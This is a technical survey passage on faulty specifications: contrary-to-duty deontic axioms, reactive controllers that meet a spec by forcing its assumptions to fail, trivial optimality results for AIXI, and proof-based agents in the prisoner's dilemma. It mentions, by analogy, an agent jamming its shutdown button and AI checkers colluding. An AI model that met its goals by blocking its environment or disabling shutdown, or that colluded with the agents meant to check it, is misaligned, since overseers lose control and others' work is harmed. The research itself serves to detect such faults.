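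The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that actual duties then depend on what the agent has decided. If actual duties are the ones that guide action, people could escape an obligation by deciding to break it, even while they can still change their minds. This would be a serious fault in a specification for an autonomous agent.

### Consistent, independent and still wrong

A model shows that a set of rules is consistent, but they may still be the wrong rules. To fit part of the AI Act to Chisholm's pattern, Lawniczak and Benzmüller added a rule that the provider of a compliant system must not take corrective action. They acknowledge that "need not" may be a better reading. A consistency check can't kill the mutant made by changing "must not" to "need not", because an ordinary model of the stricter rule also satisfies the more lenient one.

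Carmo and Jones published several versions of their axioms between 1997 and 2022. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) derives an absurd duty from the latest version, using an exam with grades A, B, C, D and F.

1. Given that James gets an A or a B, it ought to be an A. Given that he gets a C or a D, it ought to be a C.
2. In either case, then, it ought to be an A or a C.
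3. Combining the two cases, given any grade from A to D, it ought to be an A or a C.
4. Now suppose an A is out of reach, which leaves B, C and D. One axiom keeps a duty in force in any narrower situation where it can still be fulfilled, so it still ought to be an A or a C.
5. Given B, C or D, it therefore ought to be a C.

James ends up with a duty to get a C when he could get a B. Ranking the grades in the usual order gives a countermodel to step 4. "A or C" holds in the best world while an A is possible, but once an A is impossible, the best remaining grade is a B. Kjos-Hanssen discovered the argument by studying the output of a computer algebra script and verified it in the proof assistant Lean.

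The 1997 version has a different fault. Its five axioms are consistent, and Kjos-Hanssen proved that none of them follows from the other four, but he also showed that they have only three kinds of finite model. In the first, there are no duties. In the second, the only duties are to do what is already certain. In the third, exactly one world is forbidden, and the only real duty is to avoid it.

Chisholm's four sentences can be true together only in a model of the third kind, and only if the forbidden world is the only one where Jones stays at home. The axioms then imply that he tells his neighbours in every world where he goes and does not tell them in the one where he stays. In such a model Jones cannot go without telling them or tell them without going, so the two conditional rules forbid nothing that he could do.

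## Controllers that meet a specification by breaking its assumptions

Verification checks an agent that somebody has already designed, whereas reactive synthesis starts from the specification alone. A program called the synthesizer either constructs a controller that satisfies the specification or reports that none exists. The controller is a finite-state machine that reads sensor values and chooses the next action. A loose specification does more harm in synthesis than in verification, because the synthesizer may return any controller that satisfies the formula, including a bad one that a designer would otherwise have had to imagine.

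Specifications for synthesis usually take the form "assumptions → guarantees". The assumptions describe the environment, which is everything outside the controller, and the guarantees describe what the controller must do. A robot can't patrol two rooms if the door between them stays shut, so its designer must assume that it will open.

### Synthesis as a game

A synthesizer treats the problem as a game between the environment and the system. In each round, the environment picks the inputs, such as whether the door is open, and then the system picks the outputs, such as where the robot moves. The game continues forever, and the system wins if the resulting run satisfies the formula. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins against every environment, and that strategy is the controller.

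For arbitrary formulas of linear temporal logic, synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", is a restricted class of specifications that avoids this. Its assumptions and guarantees come in three kinds:

- initial conditions, which concern only the start of a run;
- safety conditions, which must hold at every step and can refer only to that step and the next;
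- liveness conditions of the form G F p, which require p to be true infinitely often.

Apart from the initial and safety conditions, a GR(1) specification looks like this:

(G F p₁ and … and G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ and … and G F qₙ)

*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, by Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, gives an algorithm in which the number of operations is quadratic in the number of states, and each operation handles a whole set of states at once. GR(1) restricts what a specification can express, but according to *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language of that name, it covers most of the well-known patterns that engineers use in temporal specifications.

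The method suits robots that share a workspace with people or other machines. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015) point out in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* that a robot with a fixed route would have to replan whenever somebody moved, whereas a synthesized controller contains a response to everything the assumptions allow. The designer divides the floor into regions, the controller decides which region to enter next, and a separate motion planner drives the robot there.

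### The robot at the door

This example adapts one from Ehlers and colleagues. A robot delivers parcels through a door that it can't open. The door does not open while the robot is standing on a mat in front of it. In each round the environment opens or shuts the door, and the robot then waits at a distance, stands on the mat or makes a delivery.

| Condition | Role | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| After a round with the robot on the mat, the door is shut | assumption | G(mat → X not open) |
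| The door is open infinitely often | assumption | G F open |
| The robot delivers only through an open door | guarantee | G(deliver → open) |
| The robot delivers infinitely often | guarantee | G F deliver |

The intended controller waits at a distance and delivers whenever the door opens. A blocking controller steps onto the mat in the first round and stays there. The environment must then break one of the two assumptions, because the door either opens while the robot is on the mat or stays shut forever. This makes the implication true whatever else happens, so the blocking controller satisfies the specification without delivering any parcels. Like the agent that jams its shutdown button, it makes the "if" part false through its own actions.

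GR(1) tools usually read the implication more strictly and require the system to keep its safety guarantees until the environment breaks a safety assumption. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) show how far this helps in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*. Their example assumes that requests arrive infinitely often and that no request is repeated before the system has granted one. Suppose the system must grant each request at the next step. On the ordinary reading, it can win by never granting anything, because further requests then cannot arrive and the first assumption fails. The strict reading rules this out, since the missing grant breaks a safety guarantee first. But if the system only has to grant each request eventually, it can win on both readings by withholding every grant. Blocking the door also wins on both readings, because the robot never delivers through a closed door.

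Synthesizers do return such controllers, and Ehlers and colleagues explain why. The standard algorithm works backwards from a goal and collects the positions from which the system can win. A position qualifies if the system can reach the goal, get closer to it, or wait while some liveness assumption remains unmet. The algorithm has to allow waiting because a robot may need to wait for a door to open. But it doesn't distinguish a door that might open from one that the robot is holding shut. In one of their tests, a robot had to patrol between two places while avoiding a moving obstacle, on the assumption that an obstacle in its way would eventually move. Unless the robot was already very close to its goal, it could head for the obstacle and trap it in a corner.

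Finding such behaviour by reading the controller is impractical. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) synthesized two controllers for a small robot that carries cargo between stations. The controllers had 3,412 and 2,888 states, though each specification had only about twenty conditions.

### Replacing the guarantees with "false"

Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli studied this fault in 2010. A specification is well-separated if the system cannot force the environment to break the assumptions. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe the standard test:

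1. Keep the assumptions as they are.
2. Replace the initial and safety guarantees with "true" and the liveness guarantees with "false".
3. Ask the synthesizer whether the system can still win from any position that the environment can reach.

Nothing satisfies G F false, so the system can win the altered game only by making the assumptions fail. In the door example it wins by stepping onto the mat, so the specification is not well-separated.

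A vacuity check also replaces part of a formula with "false", but it examines one finished agent. The intended controller would pass that check, because the altered formula fails on any run where the door keeps opening. The well-separation test searches all possible controllers, so it finds the blocking controller even if nobody has thought of it.

Tools can also narrow the fault down to a core, a minimal set of assumptions that causes it. Here the core contains both assumptions. The door could open whatever the robot did if the assumption about the mat were removed, and the environment could leave the door shut if the assumption about the door opening were removed.

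One repair is to weaken the assumption that the door opens:

G F (open or mat)

A robot that stays on the mat now makes this assumption true, so the robot must deliver, and the blocking controller fails. The new specification also passes the test, because the assumption holds if the robot keeps returning to the mat, and the environment can open the door if the robot stays away. Ehlers and colleagues object that a realistic specification may need many such exceptions and that finding them by hand defeats the purpose of synthesis.

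The designer could instead add a guarantee that the robot never stands on the mat. On the strict reading, no controller could then win by blocking the door. The test would still report a fault, because it replaces the new guarantee with "true". It checks only the assumptions, so it can report a fault for a move that the guarantees forbid.

### How often specifications fail

Maoz and Ringert (2016) tested 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* and found that the fault was common. Their tool computes the core and a strategy that forces the environment to break its assumptions.

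Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, look for a different fault, in which part of a specification is redundant regardless of the controller. Checking a guarantee for this fault amounts to the independence test for Chisholm's four sentences, with runs as the countermodels. They also check for redundant variable values and compute a vacuity core that shows where the redundancy comes from. They report that such faults are common in benchmark specifications and that deleting the redundant parts can make synthesis much faster.

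The door specification has no such redundancy, since neither assumption implies the other and neither guarantee follows from the remaining conditions. The blocking controller still satisfies the door specification, so a specification needs both tests.

*Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma'ayan and Maoz, 2023) followed 20 students, in ten teams, who spent a semester writing specifications for patrolling robots, a vacuum cleaner and traffic lights. The students produced 599 versions of 88 specifications, of which 12% were unrealizable. Six of the ten teams reported problems with well-separation. These problems were less frequent than unrealizable specifications but harder to notice, because the synthesizer still produced a controller. The students often discovered the fault only after watching the controller run for some time.

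One student team assumed that a robot's engine fault disappears in the same round in which the robot reaches its starting point. But the environment moves first, so it can't respond to the robot's move in that round. A robot next to its starting point could therefore break the assumption by moving there while the fault was on. The team fixed this by letting the fault disappear one round later. The diagnostic tools were less helpful on large specifications. For one large specification, the strategy that demonstrated the problem had more than 150 states, and the team could not follow it.

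Every team still found bugs in specifications that were both realizable and well-separated. One team had written some rules as assumptions when they should have been guarantees, and neither check detected the mistake. Running the controller on selected scenarios can reveal some of these errors. Ma'ayan, Maoz and Rozi (2022) developed a method for generating such scenarios and used mutation testing to evaluate it. The scenarios it generated had a mutation score 1.7 times that of randomly generated ones.

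### Remedies and their costs

Bloem and colleagues summarize three conditions that Nicolás D'Ippolito and colleagues proposed for excluding what they call anomalous controllers. An assumption-preserving controller never prevents the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. A best-effort controller may prevent this only if no controller that achieves the guarantees could have avoided doing so at that point. The blocking robot meets neither of these two conditions, since the intended controller delivers parcels and lets the door open.

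Their remaining condition, compatibility, applies to the specification and requires that the environment be able to fulfil the assumptions whatever the system does. Every controller for a compatible specification is assumption-preserving. A synthesizer can check compatibility by swapping the two players' roles, and MTSA's *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, a guide to one synthesis tool, describes a built-in command for the check. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) goes further and counts something as an environment assumption only if the agent cannot make it false. Requiring compatibility forces designers to rewrite specifications like the one for the door, even though a good controller for them already exists. Bloem and colleagues consider it a rather strong requirement.

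They also compare eleven approaches to assumptions against four aims. A system should be correct, continue to do its best after an assumption fails, keep trying when it cannot guarantee success, and cooperate with its environment. None of the eleven meets all four aims. Two of them do most to encourage cooperation:

- Assume-guarantee synthesis designs two components together, and each must work with any version of the other that meets its own specification. This can rule out every solution. Suppose one component must signal exactly one step after the other does, and also at least every second step. Some pairs of components would manage this, but the other component may signal less often without breaking its own specification, so the method finds no solution.
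- Rational synthesis assumes that every component pursues a known goal and has no reason to deviate from the strategy proposed for it. The controller may fail if another component changes its behaviour, even if the new behaviour still meets that component's specification.

A more direct remedy is to change the synthesis algorithm. Ehlers and colleagues require that at every point of a run, some continuation fulfils both the assumptions and the guarantees. In a maze of 32 by 32 cells, ordinary synthesis took about 28 seconds, while their cooperative version took about 464 seconds and used almost three times as much memory. Under some specifications, the environment can always bring the run to a point where no such continuation exists, so no cooperative controller is possible.

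Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, impose a similar condition called non-conflictingness, which requires that at every point in a run the environment can still fulfil its liveness assumptions. Like the condition that pressing the shutdown button is always possible, this concerns branching futures, so no GR(1) formula can express it and the synthesis algorithm has to enforce it instead.

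Majumdar and colleagues use the example of a maze in which two robots must each keep returning to two corners, and both must pass through the same narrow middle. The controlled robot may assume that the other one keeps visiting its corners. The existing synthesizer slugs produced a controller that waits for the other robot to pass through the middle, then occupies one of the other robot's corners and stays there forever. Majumdar and colleagues repeated the test on larger mazes, then changed the rules so that the other robot could jump over the controlled one and could not be blocked. The table gives the number of states in each controller and the time taken to compute it.

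| Maze (columns × rows) | Blocking possible: standard | Blocking possible: non-conflicting | Blocking impossible: standard | Blocking impossible: non-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10, under 1 s | 46, under 1 s | 35, under 1 s | 50, under 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64, 21 s | 5,799, 201 s | 3,926, 37 s | 6,000, 163 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397, under 1 s | 14,259, 32 s | 4,938, 2 s | 15,465, 54 s |

Wherever blocking was possible, the standard algorithm returned a controller that blocked. These controllers are small because they leave most of the task undone. In the 3 × 20 maze, the standard controller grew from 64 states to 3,926 once it had to do the task, so the first two columns of results greatly exaggerate how much larger cooperation makes a controller. Synthesizing a cooperative controller does take longer, but the number of set operations has the same quadratic bound as in ordinary GR(1)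 synthesis.

Non-conflictingness only requires that the environment have some way to fulfil its assumptions, and Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that a real environment may be less flexible. Suppose the delivery robot stands on the mat but steps off for one round in every thousand, and delivers if the door opens in that round. From any point, the door can still open infinitely often, so this controller is non-conflicting. But if the door runs on a timer that never opens it in those rounds, the robot delivers nothing.

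More recent work tries to keep existing specifications usable. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, synthesize controllers that do not prevent any assumption from holding, even when they could, and offer faster ways to detect the fault. Conner and colleagues instead inspect the finished controller. Their auditor searches its states for deadlocks, violations of the protocol for starting actions and receiving their results, and positions from which the goal is unreachable. The last check would catch the robot on the mat. Their software blocks deployment of a controller with a confirmed defect but only warns about a failure of well-separation, since the synthesizer may still have returned a good controller.

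The tests used six task models, including one of a quadcopter's flights. One way of writing the assumption that a repeated action eventually succeeds led to realizable specifications whose controllers entered cycles from which they could never reach the goal.

### When breaking an assumption is legitimate

Suppose a security robot must sound an alarm infinitely often if an intruder enters infinitely often. It can satisfy this specification by locking the entrance, so that nobody enters again and the alarm stays silent. The owner would welcome this result, but G F enter → G F alarm has the same form as the delivery robot's formula and fails the well-separation test for the same reason. The two cases differ in what the assumption represents. Bloem and colleagues accept that forcing a violation may be intended when the environment is purely an adversary. In a large system, though, the assumptions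 often describe other components or people whose work also matters, and a controller that stops that work damages the whole system.

Blocking may also be harmless if it is temporary. The cooperative controllers of Ehlers and colleagues can trap an obstacle in a corner as long as they eventually let it leave. The best-effort condition also allows a controller to force a violation that it could avoid only by giving up its guarantees.

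Sometimes the environment breaks an assumption on its own. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When 100 or more arrive, it is reasonable for the system to miss some of its guarantees. But if the specification only says that the assumptions imply the guarantees, it no longer requires any of them, so a system that stopped serving planes altogether would still satisfy it.

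## An optimality theorem that every policy satisfies

The specifications so far have described particular behaviour, such as shutting down after a press or delivering parcels. Theorists who study ideal agents want a more general property, optimality, which they have to define for an agent when nobody knows which world it will face. One proposed definition was Pareto optimality. Marcus Hutter proved in 2002 that his theoretical agent AIXI satisfies it, but in 2015 he and Jan Leike proved that every other agent does too.

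### AIXI and its guarantee

At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history of what it has done and seen. An environment is a rule that gives the next observation and reward, or their probabilities. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there, with later rewards usually counting for less.

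AIXI does not know its environment, so it takes into account every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each of these has a positive weight, which is larger the shorter the program that describes the environment. Together the weights form a universal prior. They depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. AIXI follows the policy π with the highest weighted total:

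w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + w₃V₃(π) + …

Here V₁(π) is the value of π in environment 1, and w₁ is that environment's weight. No computer can carry out the whole calculation, so AIXI is an ideal to compare other agents with, not a design. Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no rival dominates it, meaning that no rival does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. (Among program agents that play against one another, the same term compares results for different agents. Here it compares one agent's results in different environments.) The proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which Hutter (2002) gave in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, is short:

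1. Suppose a rival dominates AIXI.
2. Multiply the rival's value in each environment by that environment's weight and add up the results. Since every weight is positive, the rival's total is higher than AIXI's.
3. But AIXI has the highest possible total by definition, so no such rival exists.

The proof requires positive weights but never uses the fact that they favour short programs, so it would work equally well for an agent with very strange weights.

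*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains how people interpreted the theorem. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because a purpose-built system starts with a good deal of knowledge about Earth that AIXI lacks. But that system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving. On this reading, Pareto optimality shows a kind of general competence. However, every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that never moves the car.

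### Buddy environments

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all the environments AIXI considers. For any policy and any rival, they construct a "buddy environment" that rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

1. Suppose a rival dominates the policy. It must then do better somewhere, so there is a history that both could produce and after which they choose different actions. Take the shortest one.
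2. Build an environment that first replays the observations and rewards of that history, whatever the agent does.
3. Let the next action decide everything. If it is the policy's action, the reward is 1 at every later step. If it is any other action, the reward is 0 at every later step.
4. In this environment the policy and the rival collect the same rewards up to the point where they differ. After that, the policy earns the maximum and the rival earns nothing. The rival therefore does worse here, so it does not dominate the policy.

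Suppose an agent can either wait or work at each step, and its policy is to always wait. The first reward counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8 and so on, so a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. The rival policy waits once. If waiting earned nothing, it works from then on, and otherwise it keeps waiting.

In the first four environments below, a given action always earns the same reward. The last is the buddy environment for this pair of policies, which first choose different actions at step 2. It gives no reward at step 1. From step 2 onwards, it gives a reward of 1 at every step if the agent waited at step 2, and no reward if the agent worked.

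| Policy | Only waiting pays | Only working pays | Both pay | Neither pays | Buddy environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Waits once, then works if unpaid | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the last column, the rival dominates the policy that always waits, so the criterion correctly rejects that policy, which ignores evidence. Adding the buddy environment stops this rival from dominating it.

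The buddy environment depends on the rival. If a rival works from the start, the buddy environment rewards waiting at step 1. If a rival waits until it sees a red light, the buddy environment shows a red light and then rewards waiting. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) extended the proof to policies that choose at random. For example, if a policy waits at step 1 with probability 0.6 and its rival does so with probability 0.5, an environment that rewards waiting at that step gives the policy an advantage of 0.1.

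Pareto optimality has a mutation score of zero, because any change to AIXI's behaviour produces a policy that is also Pareto optimal.

### Which environments the proof needs

AIXI only considers environments that a program can simulate, so the theorem applies to Hutter's criterion only if the buddy environments are of that kind. This might look like a problem for policies that no program can compute, such as one that works at step n if the nth computer program eventually halts and waits if it does not. Computing that policy would require deciding for every program whether it halts, which no program can do.

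But a buddy environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so it never has to run the policy. If a rival first differs from the policy at step 5, the right buddy environment depends only on whether the policy waits or works at that step. One short program rewards waiting there and another rewards working, and one of the two is the right buddy environment, even if nobody can tell which. Covering all rivals may take infinitely many such programs, but each of them is finite.

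A narrower class of environments can let the criterion rule out policies, as the first four columns of the table show, but only some restrictions work. Leike and Hutter point out that a buddy environment needs only finitely many internal states, so the theorem still holds when more complicated environments are excluded. Excluding permanent punishment would not help either, because a difference in reward at a single step is enough for the policy to satisfy the criterion. The four simple environments work because each action always earns the same reward, so an agent that has seen waiting earn nothing can switch to working without risk. But the result no longer covers all computable environments, which a universal agent was meant to handle.

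### Changing the prior

Leike and Hutter also tested AIXI by changing only the universal Turing machine that determines its weights. This choice matters little for prediction. Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences, on which Hutter built AIXI, uses the same kind of prior, and switching machines changes its number of errors only by a constant. A predictor sees the next item in the sequence whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never test a false belief about actions it doesn't take.

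Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior exploits this. The construction works for any policy that a program can compute, such as always waiting. It adds an environment that behaves exactly as the original prior predicts for as long as the agent waits, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this permanent lack of reward "hell". The new environment gets about 99% of the weight and the original mixture of environments gets about 1%. Every environment still has a positive weight, so the prior is still universal.

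While the agent waits, its observations are equally likely under both hypotheses, so they never change the weights. Working has an expected value of at most about 0.01, because the agent assigns a 99% probability to it leading to hell. The expected value of waiting is the same as under the original mixture, and as long as that stays above 0.01, waiting is the only optimal action.

The resulting agents can perform very poorly. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the favoured policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows that policy and scores 1/3, while random guessing would score about 1/2. Given several slot machines, AIXI can stay forever with any one that pays something on average, even if others pay more. An agent that cares only about the next reward still predicts sequences well under any universal prior, because no threat of later punishment affects its choice.

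Hutter's positive results all still hold for these agents. The AIXI that always waits is Pareto optimal. It also learns to predict the reward its own policy will bring, but not the reward working would have brought.

If AIXI has a fixed lifetime, a different prior gives every policy the same expected value, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. For every environment in which waiting and working have certain effects, this prior includes equally weighted versions in which the two actions are swapped at some steps, and the swaps cancel out any difference in value between policies. The construction fails if the lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

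Leike's thesis adds a case about AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs that come with a proof that they do not overstate their own value. Leike alters the universal machine so that, before each answer, it searches a little further for a contradiction in arithmetic and would give an absurd answer if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the altered machine behaves exactly like the original, which makes it an equivalent mutant. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so no program passes the verification, and the agent has no policy to follow.

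### An intelligence score that depends on the machine

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the same weighted total that AIXI maximises. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents this score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as its upper bound. AIXI has the highest score by construction if the score and the agent use the same machine.

Changing the machine can produce almost any result. An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another machine's scale. We can also rig a scale against a given AIXI by putting 99% of the weight on an environment where that AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other leads to a reward of 1 forever. The AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while agents that start with a different action score at least 0.99. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine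 gives a score within 0.01 of the maximum.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but excluding them requires a definition of "natural", and nobody has found a satisfactory one. One idea is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, using short translation programs. For the dogmatic prior described above, simulating the original machine takes at most 7 extra bits. The length of the translation program in the other direction depends partly on how complicated the favoured policy is, and "always wait" is very simple. This requirement therefore does little to exclude the worst cases, and somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

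In the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant describes an AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid" because, under its prior, printing anything else risks hell. Another suggests a learning phase in which an operator forces the agent to try other outputs. The objection is that no one would know when the agent had explored enough. Its prior might favour a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no reasonable learning phase would test that. The choice of prior is therefore hard to avoid, because the right amount of exploration also depends on which dangers are plausible.

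### A necessary condition and its replacements

Hutter can reply that he never offered Pareto optimality as sufficient. In both 2002 and 2003, he called it "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal". That is true and consistent with the 2015 theorem, but the condition is not useful because every agent meets it.

Hutter had also proposed a stricter criterion, balanced Pareto optimality. Another policy may do better in some environments, but its weighted gains there must not exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. This can rule out the policy that always waits, because another policy's large gain where only working is rewarded may outweigh its small loss in a buddy environment. But Leike shows that the criterion is equivalent to having the highest intelligence score, so it depends on the machine in the same way. AIXI satisfies it by definition under its own weights, however bad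 they are.

Other criteria compare an agent with the best policy for its actual environment. No agent can match that policy from the start in every environment. Hutter gives an example with two environments. In one, the agent receives a reward of 1 forever if its first action is A and 0 forever if it is B. In the other, the effects are reversed. Whatever the agent does first, it gets no reward in one of them. Asymptotic optimality therefore ignores past losses and requires only that the value of the agent's policy, from the situation it has reached, approach the best value still attainable. The policy that always waits fails this test in an environment that rewards only working, because its value stays at 0 while the best is 1.

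AIXI can also be suboptimal in this sense, as Laurent Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010). Leike gives a version of the argument in which one action always earns 1/2, while trying the other brings a long stretch without reward. After enough fruitless attempts, AIXI stops trying the second action. If the environment later changes so that this action leads to a steady reward of 1, AIXI never finds out, and its value stays 1/2 below the optimum. This happens under every universal prior, so the fault lies with the agent rather than with an unlucky choice of universal Turing machine.

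How demanding the criterion is depends on how the shortfall has to shrink:

- Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall to approach zero with probability 1. No policy that chooses its actions without randomness achieves this in all computable environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a more lenient version that tolerates a small remaining shortfall. Deterministic policies still fail if the tolerance is below 1/4, but the agent introduced there, which sometimes acts at random, meets the lenient version.
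- Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected shortfall to approach zero. Leike proved that Thompson sampling achieves this. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again.
- Weak asymptotic optimality requires the average shortfall over time to approach zero. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which adds periods of exploration to AIXI's method, achieves this if the agent's planning horizon does not grow too fast.

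*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise recommends adding exploration such as Thompson sampling to AIXI. These criteria do not depend on a prior, and some policies fail them. Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only objective and nontrivial criterion that an agent can meet across all computable environments.

But an agent can satisfy the criterion even after falling into a trap where every action earns 0 forever, because the best value still attainable is 0 and the agent attains it. The criterion even pushes agents towards traps, because an agent that avoided every suspicious region might miss a large reward in one of them. BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

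Regret would reveal the ruined agent's failure because it counts past losses. It is the total reward an agent has forgone compared with the best policy, and a good learner's regret per step should approach zero. No agent can guarantee this in Hutter's pair of environments, since one wrong action loses the agent a full unit of reward at every step. Leike proved that Thompson sampling achieves it in recoverable environments, where an agent can eventually make up for its mistakes, provided that later rewards are discounted in a suitably regular way.

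## Program agents in the prisoner's dilemma

AIXI is too large to run, so theorists can test an optimality criterion on it only by proof. Programs that play a single simple game are easier to study. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes several whose behaviour a reader can work out by hand. They can serve as a test suite for checking whether a specification of a good player separates good players from bad ones.

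In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. In one common version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so classical game theory predicts that both players defect. In the version with programs, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing. The game has only one round, so neither player can build a reputation.

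- CooperateBot always cooperates.
- DefectBot always defects.
- CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.
- FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.
- PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and also that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Otherwise it defects.

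The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also express facts about programs and proofs, because both can be encoded as numbers. PrudentBot's second clause uses PA+1, a slightly stronger system that adds the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot and PrudentBot are idealised because they search all possible proofs, which no real program could finish doing.

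### Löb's theorem

When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, and it is easy to conclude that both defect because neither can move first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists had faced this question in his presence, and that all of them got it wrong at first.

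The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "PA proves φ", then PA proves φ. So PA can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway.

Suppose two programmers each write a FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first bot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second bot cooperates with the first.

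1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, so both cooperate.

The argument uses only what the programs do, so it still works if one is written in Python and the other in C++.

### Four conditions and five programs

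A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot have this property as long as everything PA proves is true, because they cooperate only after proving that their opponent cooperates with them.

| Program | Unexploitable | Cooperates with itself | Defects against CooperateBot | Cooperates with a rewritten copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
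| CooperateBot | no | yes | no | yes |
| DefectBot | yes | no | yes | no |
| CliqueBot | yes | yes | yes | no |
| FairBot | yes | yes | no | yes |
| PrudentBot | yes | yes | yes | yes |

DefectBot is trivially unexploitable because it never cooperates. The next two conditions rule out DefectBot but not CliqueBot, which fails only against the rewritten copy, even if the only change is an added comment. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard invented CliqueBot independently in the 1980s. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the language of recursion theory, so the two versions would have defected against each other.

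The condition about CooperateBot is debatable, because FairBot's willingness to cooperate with a trusting opponent could count as a virtue. Barasz and colleagues reply with the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so in a sense it is "cooperating". Nobody would go out and infect their friends in return. On this view, most things that act like CooperateBot are not owed anything.

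In some settings, designers would not want agents to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work as mutual cooperation. A designer of such agents would want to reverse the second and fourth conditions.

### A chain of worlds

Barasz and colleagues call FairBot and PrudentBot modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler modal agents. CooperateBot and DefectBot are also modal agents, since they ignore their opponents. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats two programs differently even when they behave identically.

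Matches between modal agents can be worked out in provability logic, which adds the operator □ to ordinary logic. A single possible-worlds model is enough for these matches. Its worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each world is related to all lower-numbered worlds, so □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every lower-numbered world.

No worlds lie below world 0, so every statement counts as provable there, even a contradiction. World 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent. Three rules connect the chain to what the programs do:

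- PA proves a statement about a match if the statement is true at every world.
- PA+1 proves it if it is true at every world from world 1 onwards.
- The statement is actually true if it is true at all worlds from some point onwards.

The last rule requires each agent's action to eventually stop changing. *Modal Combat for Games Other Than the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mennen, 2017) gives a short proof that it does. Once φ fails at some world, □φ is false at every higher world, so □φ can change only once, from true to false. A modal agent's action depends on finitely many such statements, so it can change only finitely many times.

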